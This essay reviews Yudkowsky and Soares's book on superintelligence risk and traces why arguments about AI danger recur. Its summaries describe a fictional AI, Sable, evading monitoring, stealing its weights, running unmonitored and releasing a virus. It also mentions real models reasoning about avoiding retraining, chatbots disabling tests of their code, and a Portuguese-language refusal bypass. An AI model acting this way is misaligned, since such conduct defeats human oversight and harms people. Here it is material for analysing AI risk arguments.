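Machines that learn the wrong purposes and machines that resist correction are both central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky had been making much of the case for about twenty years and wrote many of the older versions, so the book is an unusually clear example of an author repeating his own arguments. In 2000 he founded an institute to build a superintelligence, but he came to see superintelligence as a grave danger and changed the institute's purpose. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

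### The thesis, the story and the ban

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the book spends little time on when this might happen and that its warning is not about any existing AI system.

The first of the book's three parts gives the argument for the claim in its title. Engineers grow an AI system through training rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading its billions of numbers. A system trained to succeed will act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win, but what it wants may have little to do with what its makers intended.

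*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander describes several possible outcomes in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat to it happily and constantly. If training goes slightly differently, Mink prefers artificial partners and kills everyone. In another version, it spends eternity receiving nonsense text that excites it more than any conversation. Mink doesn't hate anyone in any of these versions. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

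The second part is a story about Sable, an AI that gets smarter the more chips it runs on. Its maker, Galvanic, leaves it working on hard mathematics for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons in strings of numbers, not English, and drifts into ways of thinking that Galvanic's monitoring doesn't recognise. It decides to escape and finds a way to pass this aim to the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version contact one another, steal Sable's weights, hack cryptocurrency accounts and rent computers to run a copy of Sable that nobody is monitoring.

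Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the data centres running. Instead it releases a virus that feels like a light cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. People desperate for cures hand over more and more chips, and AI takes over much of the work that the sick can no longer do. Eventually Sable has the resources to make itself superintelligent without losing its aims. It then either kills people directly or expands its factories until their waste heat boils the oceans.

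The third part proposes an international treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence. An international body would monitor anyone who owned more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. The treaty would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored all warnings, the other countries would bomb it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation.

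*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to one of the book's critics by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, puts the price of eight such chips at more than $200,000, so few private buyers would notice the limit. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. The ban on efficiency research is needed to keep the chip limit effective. If efficiency kept tripling every year, after seven years eight chips could do the work of about 17,500 today (8 × 3⁷).

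### Eight claims and their earlier versions

Two further texts help to date the book's claims. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists as further reading in its guide *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The pictures with tanks showed cloudy days and the pictures without them showed sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, but it shows that Yudkowsky was already worried about machines learning the wrong aims.

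| Claim in the book | Part of the argument | Earliest version found | What the book renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is grown, not crafted | Premise | Turing, 1950 | An account of how developers train today's language models |
| Training yields alien preferences | Mechanism | Yudkowsky, 2008, with the tank story | Odd behaviour by real chatbots, and the story of Mink |
| Human evolution shows how this happens | Evidence | Yudkowsky's blog posts of 2007 and 2008 | New examples, such as artificial sweeteners |
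| An indifferent AI would use up what people need, and people themselves | Mechanism | Bostrom's paperclip factories, 2003 | Little beyond the wording |
| Humanity gets only one real attempt | Premise | Wiener, 1960, on training a machine for nuclear war | Comparisons with space probes, reactors and computer security |
| The usual objections fail | Defence of the premises | Butler, 1863, for two of them; the others by 2008 | Longer answers in an online supplement |
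| An AI could take over in secret | Evidence, as an illustration | Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Details from current AI, such as reasoning in numbers |
| The world should ban superintelligence | Remedy | Butler, 1863, against all machines; Joy, 2000, against some research | A limit on chips and a draft treaty |

The book's conclusion is not new, since I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that an explosion of machine intelligence might exterminate humanity. Older versions of any of the book's arguments may still turn up, and some of the matches found so far are much closer than others. Samuel Butler and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both argue for stopping a technology, but they have little else in common.

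Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one attempt closely resembles Wiener's example of a machine for nuclear war, which its programmers can train only on war games. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can safely test only AIs too weak to take over, and that the first AI strong enough to do so may behave differently. In both arguments, disaster follows because the safe tests differ from the case that matters.

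One of the cleverer details in the takeover story has a precedent. Vaniver (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a LessWrong discussion of the book, notes that Sable, the AI in the story, considers improving itself but decides to wait because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. F-2, the machine in Campbell's 1932 story, took no such precaution and was attacked by its own creation.

In 2008, Yudkowsky lacked evidence from working systems of this kind. The book mentions AI models that, in 2024, reasoned about how to avoid retraining when they found signs that their makers planned to change their goals. It also describes chatbots that companies had trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals. This example shows that training can teach a narrower rule than the trainers intended, but not that the chatbots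 had alien aims. Transformer's *Book review* criticises the book for using far too little of the new evidence while giving five pages to how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl happened.

### New technology, same conclusion

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier makes the most detailed case that the book repeats its authors' older arguments. She takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, but she traces the core of MIRI's view to texts written mostly between 2005 and 2008. Yudkowsky then expected programmers to write AI by hand and was sceptical of neural networks, a view he has since called a mistake. She writes that modern AI is designed and trained differently and has different requirements for progress, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed".

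Collier's best example is the claim that AI is grown. The book treats this as a reason to expect alien values, but Yudkowsky already expected them in 2006, when he thought programmers would craft AI. Collier adds that growing AI might even make it less alien, because developers train it on human writing. The book's examples of strangeness include Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became openly hostile after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, but Collier considers jealousy a very human motive. She also notes that such hostility had become extremely rare by September 2025. Harms replies that nobody knows whether Sydney had motives, let alone human ones. He also doubts that current methods work well, since chatbots have drawn some users into psychosis and have quietly disabled tests of code they wrote.

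Collier also argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers only old objections. Its fifth chapter takes up five reasons why a superintelligence might spare people: it might find them useful, trade with them, have a use for some altered kind of human, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. She says people had raised all five by 2008.

Two of these ideas, that people might be useful to machines and that machines might keep them as pets, go back to Butler's 1863 letter. Butler warned that machines would keep people, and by 2025 that prospect had become an objection to the worse warning that AI would kill everyone.

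Her claim covers only that chapter, however. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11* shows that the book also discusses interpretability research, which tries to read an AI's internal workings. People had little need for such research when they expected to write those workings themselves. The same chapter also discusses whether AI could solve the alignment problem for us, but that idea dates back to Good's 1965 paper.

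Alexander makes a similar complaint. Around 2005, people often said nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Companies now routinely connect their systems, and Alexander thinks the only reasonable answer to the old objection is "lol". Yet "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" still describes ingenious ways for an AI to get online.

Yudkowsky's remedy has changed completely, though, so Collier is wrong that nothing important has changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky still hoped to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. By April 2022, as Kraus recounts, he was calling survival "unattainable", and in 2025 he and Soares were asking for a ban.

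The main reason had also shifted. In 2008, Yudkowsky worried that an AI might have nearly the right values but lack one that mattered, so that it cared about love and fun, for example, but not about music or freedom. In a recent remark that Harms quotes, he says that current methods are too crude to get that close. They might give an AI aims that look roughly right during training but lead to very different results once it has more options. His emphasis has moved from misstated purposes to mislearned ones, which count as a different argument under the "because" rule. This argument was already present in 2008, as the tank story shows, but it has become far more important.

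### Can anything change the conclusion?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI or on a sudden take-off. In a passage from their supplement, quoted in the discussion Vaniver started, they say they need only assume that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Harms adds that Yudkowsky and Soares designed the story of Sable to make this point. Sable can't improve itself much until it is already in control, so it wins without an intelligence explosion.

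An argument can still hold after a complete change of technology if it doesn't depend on how the machines are built. Marshall's conditions for natural selection don't mention what the machines are made of, so they apply to AI models as well as to machines made of wheels and bands. Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to stay switched on however its makers had built it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore fairly say that the arrival of neural networks was no reason to change their minds about instrumental goals.

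*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the fact that AI is grown rather than crafted as evidence of danger, so it can't also treat that fact as making no difference to the risk. If being grown makes AI more dangerous, a crafted AI must be less dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 60% for a crafted superintelligence and 95% for a grown one should become much more worried on learning that developers will grow it. If the figure was already 95% for crafted AI, the news should make no difference, and a chapter about how developers grow AI adds nothing to the case. Yudkowsky did become more pessimistic as neural networks took over, which suggests that he treated the change as bad news.

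It is harder to tell whether good news could change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. They write that if every complication in training showed up early and had an easy solution, superintelligence would be deadly only in the hands of fools. But they tend to treat successful safeguards as shallow patches that a cleverer AI will get round. They have some reason to give failures more weight than successes. A bridge that collapses under ten tonnes is unsafe, while one that holds ten may still collapse under a hundred. Still, a bridge that has held ten, twenty and forty tonnes deserves more trust at eighty than an untested one. Safeguards that keep working should likewise lower their estimate of the danger at least a little, and if no run of successes would do so, their view on this point doesn't respond to evidence.

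Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent years between the two. If he was nearly certain of disaster partly because he expected a rapid take-off, the slower progress should have made him less certain, unless he had found a new reason to replace it.

New evidence has affected at least one critic. The newsletter Changing Lanes argued in its *Book review* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never shows why a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished the piece, he added that an experiment by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. If the models were trying to prevent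 the punishment, the result supports the book's claim that AIs will want things, although wanting to spare someone from punishment is hardly an alien wish.

Collier and Harms argued about whether the book's argument needs a sudden jump. In a comment on Harms's reply, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to say the book depended on an intelligence explosion. She still thought its argument needed a radical break between the first dangerous AI and those before it, because otherwise what developers learned from the earlier systems would help them with the later ones. She noted that in the book's story, a "new sort of mind" begins to think overnight. Other commenters replied that Sable, the AI in the story, has much the same thoughts as earlier models but is better at acting on them.

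Harms compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth when there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Existing spacecraft and past missions would be very useful, but people would still get only one try. MIRI's side also compares it to a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup, and his loyalty until then doesn't prove that he will stay loyal. Collier answers that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on what people and other AIs do, and on practical limits such as how long biological experiments take.

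The examples of the asteroid and the general show that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger, but they don't show that people will fail, because some asteroid missions would succeed and some generals are loyal. Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Collier says she would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. That weaker claim still holds despite the change in technology, and it doesn't require a sudden jump. To justify near-certainty, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" would also have to show that what people learn from weaker AIs will almost never be enough, and its examples don't show this.

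### MacAskill on evolution and training

"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" uses human evolution to explain how training could produce unwanted aims. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweet food, a sex drive and many other desires. When their circumstances changed, people followed those desires and invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. The book predicts that AI will diverge from its training in the same way once it has new options.

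The philosopher William MacAskill, in a short review of the book, accepts that comparing AI training to evolution gives beginners a rough idea of how training can go wrong, but thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. Evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would go on maximising their descendants in new surroundings, whereas developers are trying to produce AI that behaves well in them. Developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, adjust its behaviour in detail, and partly inspect its inner workings. They can train against a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded. Kraus adds that no engineer was there to pause evolution, check the results and make changes.

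This criticism isn't new either. The 80,000 Hours guide lists earlier essays against the comparison, including one by the researcher Steven Byrnes.

The book's defenders reply that MacAskill treats the comparison with evolution as the whole argument. According to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter also covers how AI training differs from natural selection. On this reading, evolution shows only that what a process selects for can differ in complicated ways from what the resulting mind wants. To conclude that alignment is extremely hard, the book must also show that developers will miss some of the complications or be unable to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some to appear only after an AI has reflected on its own aims or built other AIs.

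The reply is fair, but it doesn't refute the points on MacAskill's list. Testing a model in many situations and looking inside it are ways to find complications, and detailed adjustment is a way to fix them. The history of human evolution can't show how well these methods will work on much more capable AI systems.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that calorie-free sweeteners, one of the book's examples, bring people closer to what evolution favoured, because obesity harms health and fertility. Contraception is a better example, since it directly prevents the reproduction that natural selection rewarded.

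Some critics prefer to compare AI training to animal breeding, a comparison also made in the debate over Hendrycks's argument. One answer is that breeders have never had to find out how a docile dog would behave if it could take over the world. Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it that chance, and a clever AI may recognise a simulated one.

MacAskill also distinguishes an AI that is imperfectly aligned from one that is catastrophically misaligned. Harms later conceded that "Will", apparently MacAskill, was probably right about a distinction of this kind for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI that was only roughly corrigible might still decline to seize power, at least some of the time, which would give people a chance to improve it. Like Collier, MacAskill mainly questions MIRI's certainty. He asks how anyone can be so confident that only a worldwide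 ban will make a meaningful difference if today's safety work is useful but insufficient.

### An old case for new readers

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the world needs another explanation of why AI could be dangerous. He cites figures showing that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it. Even people who think they know the argument, he writes, have mostly heard a few stray sentences of it, much as everyone knows about the *Odyssey* but few have read a line. Alexander himself found the argument too familiar to go through again, and he puts the risk of catastrophe below 25%, far lower than the book does. He still recommends it to ordinary readers as a good introduction.

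Collier instead tells newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, because the book leaves out parts of the argument that the posts explain. Vaniver thinks Yudkowsky and Soares were right to aim for a book that wouldn't date. If they had written a topical book two years earlier, they might have spent a chapter on "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, just before companies began building AIs that act.

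Some reviewers found something new in the book. Harms already knew MIRI's arguments well, but says the book helped him see how little they depend on an intelligence explosion. Kraus places it in a long line of warnings that includes those by Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell, but thinks it stands out in several ways. It avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because people disagree so much about what the term means, and it makes few forecasts. Kraus considers the drastic remedy it proposes to be its defining feature.

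Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, backed by air strikes on rogue data centres, in *Time* magazine in 2023. The book and MIRI's supplement turned this into a more detailed plan, including a draft treaty. Alexander thought the detail was in the wrong place. He had little doubt that the major powers could enforce a ban once they agreed on one, because they have managed arms control before, but he wanted to know how anyone would get them to agree.

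## Why the same arguments keep coming back

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their own case in 2025 because they still believed it. It is harder to explain why C. Maxwell Cade warned in 1966 of nearly the same trap as the professor in *Erewhon*, or why Pinker's objections sound so much like Samuel's. An explanation has to cover both why people returned to the subject and why they made the same arguments. Most proposed causes account for only one of these.

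Nobody seems to have counted how often popular books on AI risk repeat older arguments or cite older texts, so any explanation of the repetition has to rely mostly on examples. The closest figure is from Bostrom, who said in 2013 that the Scopus database of academic literature held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. This shows how little academics had written about extinction, but it doesn't measure how often arguments are repeated.

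### Arguments that fit any machine

Arguments about machines usually rest on some facts about the machines of their time, and some of those facts stop being true when the technology changes. The humans in *R.U.R.* could bargain with the robots because only they held the secret formula for making more. Nobody could bargain that way with software that can copy itself. Good's reasoning, by contrast, depends only on there being a machine that designs machines better than people do, whatever it is made of.

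Suppose technology changes fundamentally three times, and a premise about a particular kind of machine has a 70% chance of remaining true through each change. An argument that depends on one such premise has a 34% chance of lasting through all three changes, and an argument that depends on three independent ones has a 4% chance. An argument that depends on none is certain to last. Even if writers start with equal numbers of each type, most of the arguments still in use at the end will be those that don't depend on a particular kind of machine.

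This explains which arguments last, but not who restates them or when. It is also little help in judging whether they are true. For example, the claim that powerful things can be dangerous would survive any change in technology because it has so little specific content.

Some arguments change with the technology because they are less general than they look. The tales of genies and wishes seemed to apply to any machine until chatbots made literal-mindedness less of a worry.

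### New readers and new machines

An author who writes for the general public can't assume that readers know what an instrumental goal is, so the book has to spend many pages going through the whole argument from the beginning. Introductory books on evolution all explain natural selection, and this repetition doesn't mean that biologists have run out of ideas. Alexander's figures on how few Americans had used ChatGPT suggest that many readers still needed an introduction in 2025.

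Popular books share so many premises because each has to introduce the argument to readers who don't know it. That doesn't explain why the argument is also repeated among specialists, such as the readers of *Science* whom Wiener addressed. Nor does it explain why the argument returns at particular times, since there are always people who haven't met it.

Advances in AI explain more of the timing. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) acknowledges that worries about computing are old. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became well known for a 1976 book criticising the young field of AI. But the paper argues that recent advances have brought such worries to the public on a different scale, partly because systems that find patterns for themselves seem to threaten a wider range of mental work than earlier computers did.

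The paper also says that the most prominent warnings are about hypothetical future machines rather than present ones. An advance in AI can therefore revive an argument without adding much evidence for it. A chatbot that writes good essays makes a superintelligence easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would resist being switched off.

The dates of the seven recent books give weak support to this explanation. Four appeared in the ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three in the four years since, so the rate nearly doubled, from about 0.4 books a year to nearly 0.8. But the seven are a selection of well-known titles, and finding two more from the earlier period would remove over half of the difference in rate. Barrat and Bostrom also published years before chatbots could hold much of a conversation, and Butler was prompted by a book about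 animals and plants rather than by an advance in thinking machines.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave a general account of how public concern rises and falls. He was writing about the environment, soon after the first Earth Day, as Gupta (2015) notes, and he had noticed that concern was growing much faster than the environment was changing. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

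1. A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they will be when people finally notice.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also feels confident that somebody can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be very expensive, and that the arrangements causing the problem benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people like driving.
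4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others are bored, and by then a newer issue is competing for their attention.
5. The issue enters a "twilight realm" in which interest revives only now and then. Organisations and programmes founded during the surge usually survive, so the issue still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began.

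The last stage is the most relevant to why the arguments recur. Once an issue has been prominent, there are organisations that know the arguments and can supply them whenever interest returns. MIRI has done this for AI risk, though Yudkowsky founded it long before any surge of public alarm.

The third stage of Downs's cycle fits too. Much of the argument over slowing AI down is about who would lose by it, and Downs expected that some people would benefit from whatever causes the problems that go through the cycle.

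He gave two other features of these problems, and neither fits AI takeover well. First, only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15% of the population, so most people soon lose interest. A machine takeover would affect everyone. Second, the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. Stories about machines seizing control of the world have entertained people for a century, so the subject may hold their attention longer than poverty or bad public transport does.

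More importantly, the problems Downs described already existed. People could observe the conditions, so he could say that public alarm had little to do with them. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet. But AI has become much more capable over the same years that concern about it has grown, and that concern might be a reasonable response.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) pointed out that Downs relied on his own perception of one issue rather than on data. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the United States government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Nearly every area of policy had a clear peak. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental policy came after 1969, and the rest in the 1960s. Some areas peaked more than once. In natural resources, 26% of the changes came in the 1930s,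 8% in the 1950s and 29% from 1970 onwards.

In the five areas they compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, as Downs's last stage implies. Housing is an exception that they don't discuss. It had 17% of its changes in the 1930s, before its peak, and an average of about 16% per period in the three later ones.

These figures are for government offices, and publishers may behave differently. Nisbet (2006) noted that researchers had often observed waves of media attention but had done little to specify or test what drives them. A wave of books about AI is therefore consistent with Downs's cycle, but it doesn't show that his mechanism produced it.

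### Orben's cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben was studying the effects of social media when she came across a 1941 article on radio. Its author, the paediatrician Mary Preston, had concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben told the writer Jason Feifer that it felt like "exactly the same conversation I've been having for three years", according to an extract from his book published by Future.

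In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) explained the similarity with a four-stage cycle. She named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever.

1. *Panic creation.* A new technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with something that already worries them, such as violence among teenagers. They tend to assume that technology changes society while society can do little to steer technology. In one study, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.
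2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain by being seen to act, and a new technology is easier to confront than poverty or poor schools. They pass the search for answers to scientists, who gain funding and prestige.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* The scientists have no shared theory that would let them build on studies of earlier technologies. They begin by asking whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children, which content and in what circumstances.
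4. *No progress, new panic.* The research takes so long that the technology has become hard to control by the time good answers arrive. Then a newer technology catches the public's attention, and researchers start again.

Parts of this fit the history of AI warnings well. The belief that nobody can stop technology appears in Moravec's remark that a culture has "very little choice" about building intelligent machines. The third stage resembles the debate about machine purposes, in which Pinker and Bostrom argued about much the same questions as Samuel and Wiener had.

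But Orben was explaining fears about children and media. In her examples, the people sounding the alarm rarely thought they were in danger themselves, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect to die along with everyone else. The fears she describes also move from one product to the next, as when people stopped worrying about radio and began worrying about television. The fear of a machine takeover has been about the same thing since Butler, a future machine more capable than people, and each new invention has only made that machine seem closer.

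This difference affects whether such fears fade. According to the psychological study *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* notes that portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all set off panics about privacy before people got used to them, and suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade in the same way. That is plausible for chatbots, which people can try for themselves, but people can't get used to a superintelligence before one exists.

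In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, on which Orben draws, politicians, editors and other respected figures condemn a threat from outside their own ranks. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI reverses this pattern, because many of the leading warnings of catastrophe come from the chief executives, scientists and investors behind the technology. The same people ask for enormous investment and subsidised energy so that they can build it before China does. Commercial interest may help explain why these warnings are now so prominent, but it can't explain where the arguments came from, because Butler and Wiener had no commercial stake in AI.

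In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady uses the idea of a panic cycle to argue that lawmakers should hold off on new rules aimed at generative AI until the "hysteria" has passed. Orben's model doesn't fully support his argument. She describes panics that ended because the public moved on, whatever the evidence showed, so we can't tell from the end of a panic whether the worry was mistaken.

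### How far back today's debate looks

Researchers can reinvent an argument only if they don't know that someone has already made it. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2018 that when current debates about AI cover their own history at all, they "rarely look back further" than the arrival of the digital computer in the 1940s and 1950s.

Taylor and Dorin collected stories, essays and scientific speculation about machines that reproduce and evolve, from Disraeli's *Coningsby* in 1844 to Philip K. Dick's stories in the mid-1950s. They grouped the predictions by what would happen to human control, the human body and society. Their survey shows that there was plenty of older material for today's writers to overlook, but not how often they overlook it. Taylor and Dorin didn't sample recent texts and count the dates of the works cited, so their statement about current debate is an informed impression.

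They also acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and that young white men wrote most of what they found, which may have made the selection gloomier. Because they looked for machines that reproduce, their survey also includes little about machines given the wrong purpose.

Some examples support Taylor and Dorin's claim and others count against it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good, but S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story *Automata* had already described machines that design their own offspring. By contrast, *History of AI Risk Thought*, an Alignment Forum article by pedrochaves, begins with Butler in 1863. The article summarises Muehlhauser's work, so the two count as one counterexample. Both are histories, which are expected to cover early sources, so Taylor and Dorin could still be right about the debate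 as a whole. Anyone with copies of the popular books could test the claim by counting their references from before 1940.

Old arguments return partly because writers who don't know the earlier texts can't build on them or explain what has changed since. Sometimes they had no chance to read them, as with Marshall's long-unpublished paper. Ideas can also spread after people have lost track of the source. In George Eliot's 1879 dialogue on machine evolution, the narrator, asked where he got his ideas, replies that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

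Forgetting an old argument doesn't give anyone a reason to write it again. Arguments can also return without being forgotten, since Forster and Turing both acknowledged Butler.

### Ready-made stories

Writers use old stories to help readers picture a machine that nobody has built. Wiener used the monkey's paw and Russell used King Midas. Readers already know how these stories end, so they grasp the danger at once.

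The American science-fiction magazines of the 1930s brought Butler's ideas to new readers. In Laurence Manning's *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), robots from another planet are amused to hear that people think they are the masters of their machines. The robots observe that people feed and look after the machines and improve them every year, so the machines evolve while humans do all the work. In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a machine's makers tell it to build better versions of itself. It eventually provides for all their needs, and they become helpless and start to worship it, so it leaves the planet to make them learn to live without it.

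Some critics think stories are the real source of the fear. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found two speakers who took this view. They argued that culture has conditioned people to fear AI, and that people treat robots as human and overestimate their intelligence.

The popular books mostly take care to reject the idea of machines that hate their makers, as Čapek's robots do. Bostrom's paperclip machine has no ill will towards anyone, and neither does Mink. If fiction had supplied the arguments as well as the imagery, hateful machines should be common in these books. Authors seem to pick the stories that suit their arguments and leave the rest, so fiction explains the imagery better than it explains why people make the arguments.

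### Disputes that never end

An argument may also return because nobody has proved or refuted it. In 1970, according to pedrochaves, Good hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the dangers of intelligent machines within ten years, but they didn't. Critics can therefore still credibly raise the old objections, and each new author has to deal with them again.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects many of these objections and possible replies. One sceptic rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. Other sceptics point out that people coped with earlier technologies. The survey's reply is that future machines may be too different for this experience to be a guide. That is fair, but if the past is such a poor guide, comparisons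 with human evolution or with failed space probes are weaker too.

These arguments keep coming back because the decisive evidence would come from a machine that doesn't exist. Tests on current systems can make a premise more or less plausible, but either side can say that a superintelligence would be different.

Habit must account for some of the repetition, because the lack of a settled answer doesn't fully explain it. Many unsettled questions, such as whether numbers exist, attract little public interest. Some objections also return after events have settled them, including the objection that nobody would connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

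### A small circle with large hopes

People who read, fund and argue with one another are likely to repeat the same arguments. pedrochaves traces much of the modern debate to the extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life. Vinge's ideas circulated there, and writers such as Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel emerged from its discussions. Donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good, later helped pay for academic research on existential risk. A group with salaries and institutions can keep an argument going through years when few others care about it, as MIRI has done.

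Adam Becker, a science journalist, offers a more critical version of this explanation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technologists have inherited the hope that AI will let people live forever and spread through space without running short of anything. According to Kirkus Reviews, he calls this "the ideology of technological salvation", traces it to science fiction and blames groupthink for the technology industry's lack of scepticism about it. The publisher, in a description reproduced on NetGalley, links these hopes to the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity and says that both distract people from problems such as climate change. One reviewer recognised the hopes from an earlier book by Ed Regis and thought the main change since then was that the people who held them had become rich and powerful.

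The political scientist Henry Farrell traces these ideas much further back. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026), a review that *Lawfare* first published in June 2025, compares AI's enthusiasts with the alchemists who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to spend a fortune on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. The alchemists also promised wealth, youth and endless life. He thinks such notions "long predate the working technologies we have today", and that governments are listening to them again.

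Farrell's review also suggests how the hope and the fear are connected. Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil imagined that AI might turn stars and galaxies into resources for human use, or that it might turn people into resources for its own use. Both visions assume that AI has almost no practical limits. Someone who accepts that assumption because of the hope will also find the fear easy to believe. This fits Yudkowsky's career, since he set out to build a superintelligence before he decided that it would kill everyone.

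Farrell and Becker's explanation fits other authors less well. Butler, Forster and Cade warned about dependence on machines without promising anyone immortality. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions doesn't depend on limitless technology. Kurzweil shares the hopes but has little of the fear. The alchemists Farrell describes also had a wish rather than an argument, since nobody in Prague claimed that the Philosopher's Stone would take over the world. Farrell and Becker explain well why one community kept the arguments alive and why rich people took an interest, but they don't explain why the same arguments occurred to people outside that community.

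Knowing people's motives doesn't settle whether they are right. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Motive matters most when readers have to take someone's word. If the head of an AI company says that his unreleased system is dangerously powerful, his interest in impressing investors is a good reason to doubt him. But readers can check the mathematics of the off-switch game even if they distrust the people who wrote it.

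People on either side can also question the other's motives. In *Why They Disagree*, one speaker attributed talk of existential risk to male anxiety about status, while six attributed complacency to denial, self-censorship or a lack of any gut feeling for the danger. Pointing to a motive can't be enough to refute a view, because then both sides would be refuted. Besides questioning motives, Becker argues that the promised future is physically implausible, and that claim has to be judged on the physics.

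Criticism of this community repeats itself too. A post about *More Everything Forever* on the Effective Altruism Forum calls Becker's case a "now familiar leftist critique". Critics also help spread the ideas they attack. In a review of Becker, Dave Karpf describes the problem of writing about people whose ideas seem ridiculous but who have powerful admirers. A critic has to teach these ideas to readers who had never heard of them before explaining what is wrong with them.

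### What each cause predicts

The causes can work together, but they lead to different expectations about the books.

| Cause | When books should appear | Whom they should cite | What they should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that fit any machine | At any time | Nobody in particular | The machines in the examples, but not the mechanism |
| Readers who need an introduction | At a steady rate | Few sources | Wording and examples |
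| Advances in AI | Soon after impressive new systems | Recent research and news | Evidence |
| A small, connected group | When members have time, money or a new plan | One another | Emphasis and remedy |
| Inherited hopes and fears | When technologists are rich and influential | Futurists and science fiction | Names for the same promises and dangers |
| Myths and fiction | After popular stories | Folk tales, novels and films | The setting |
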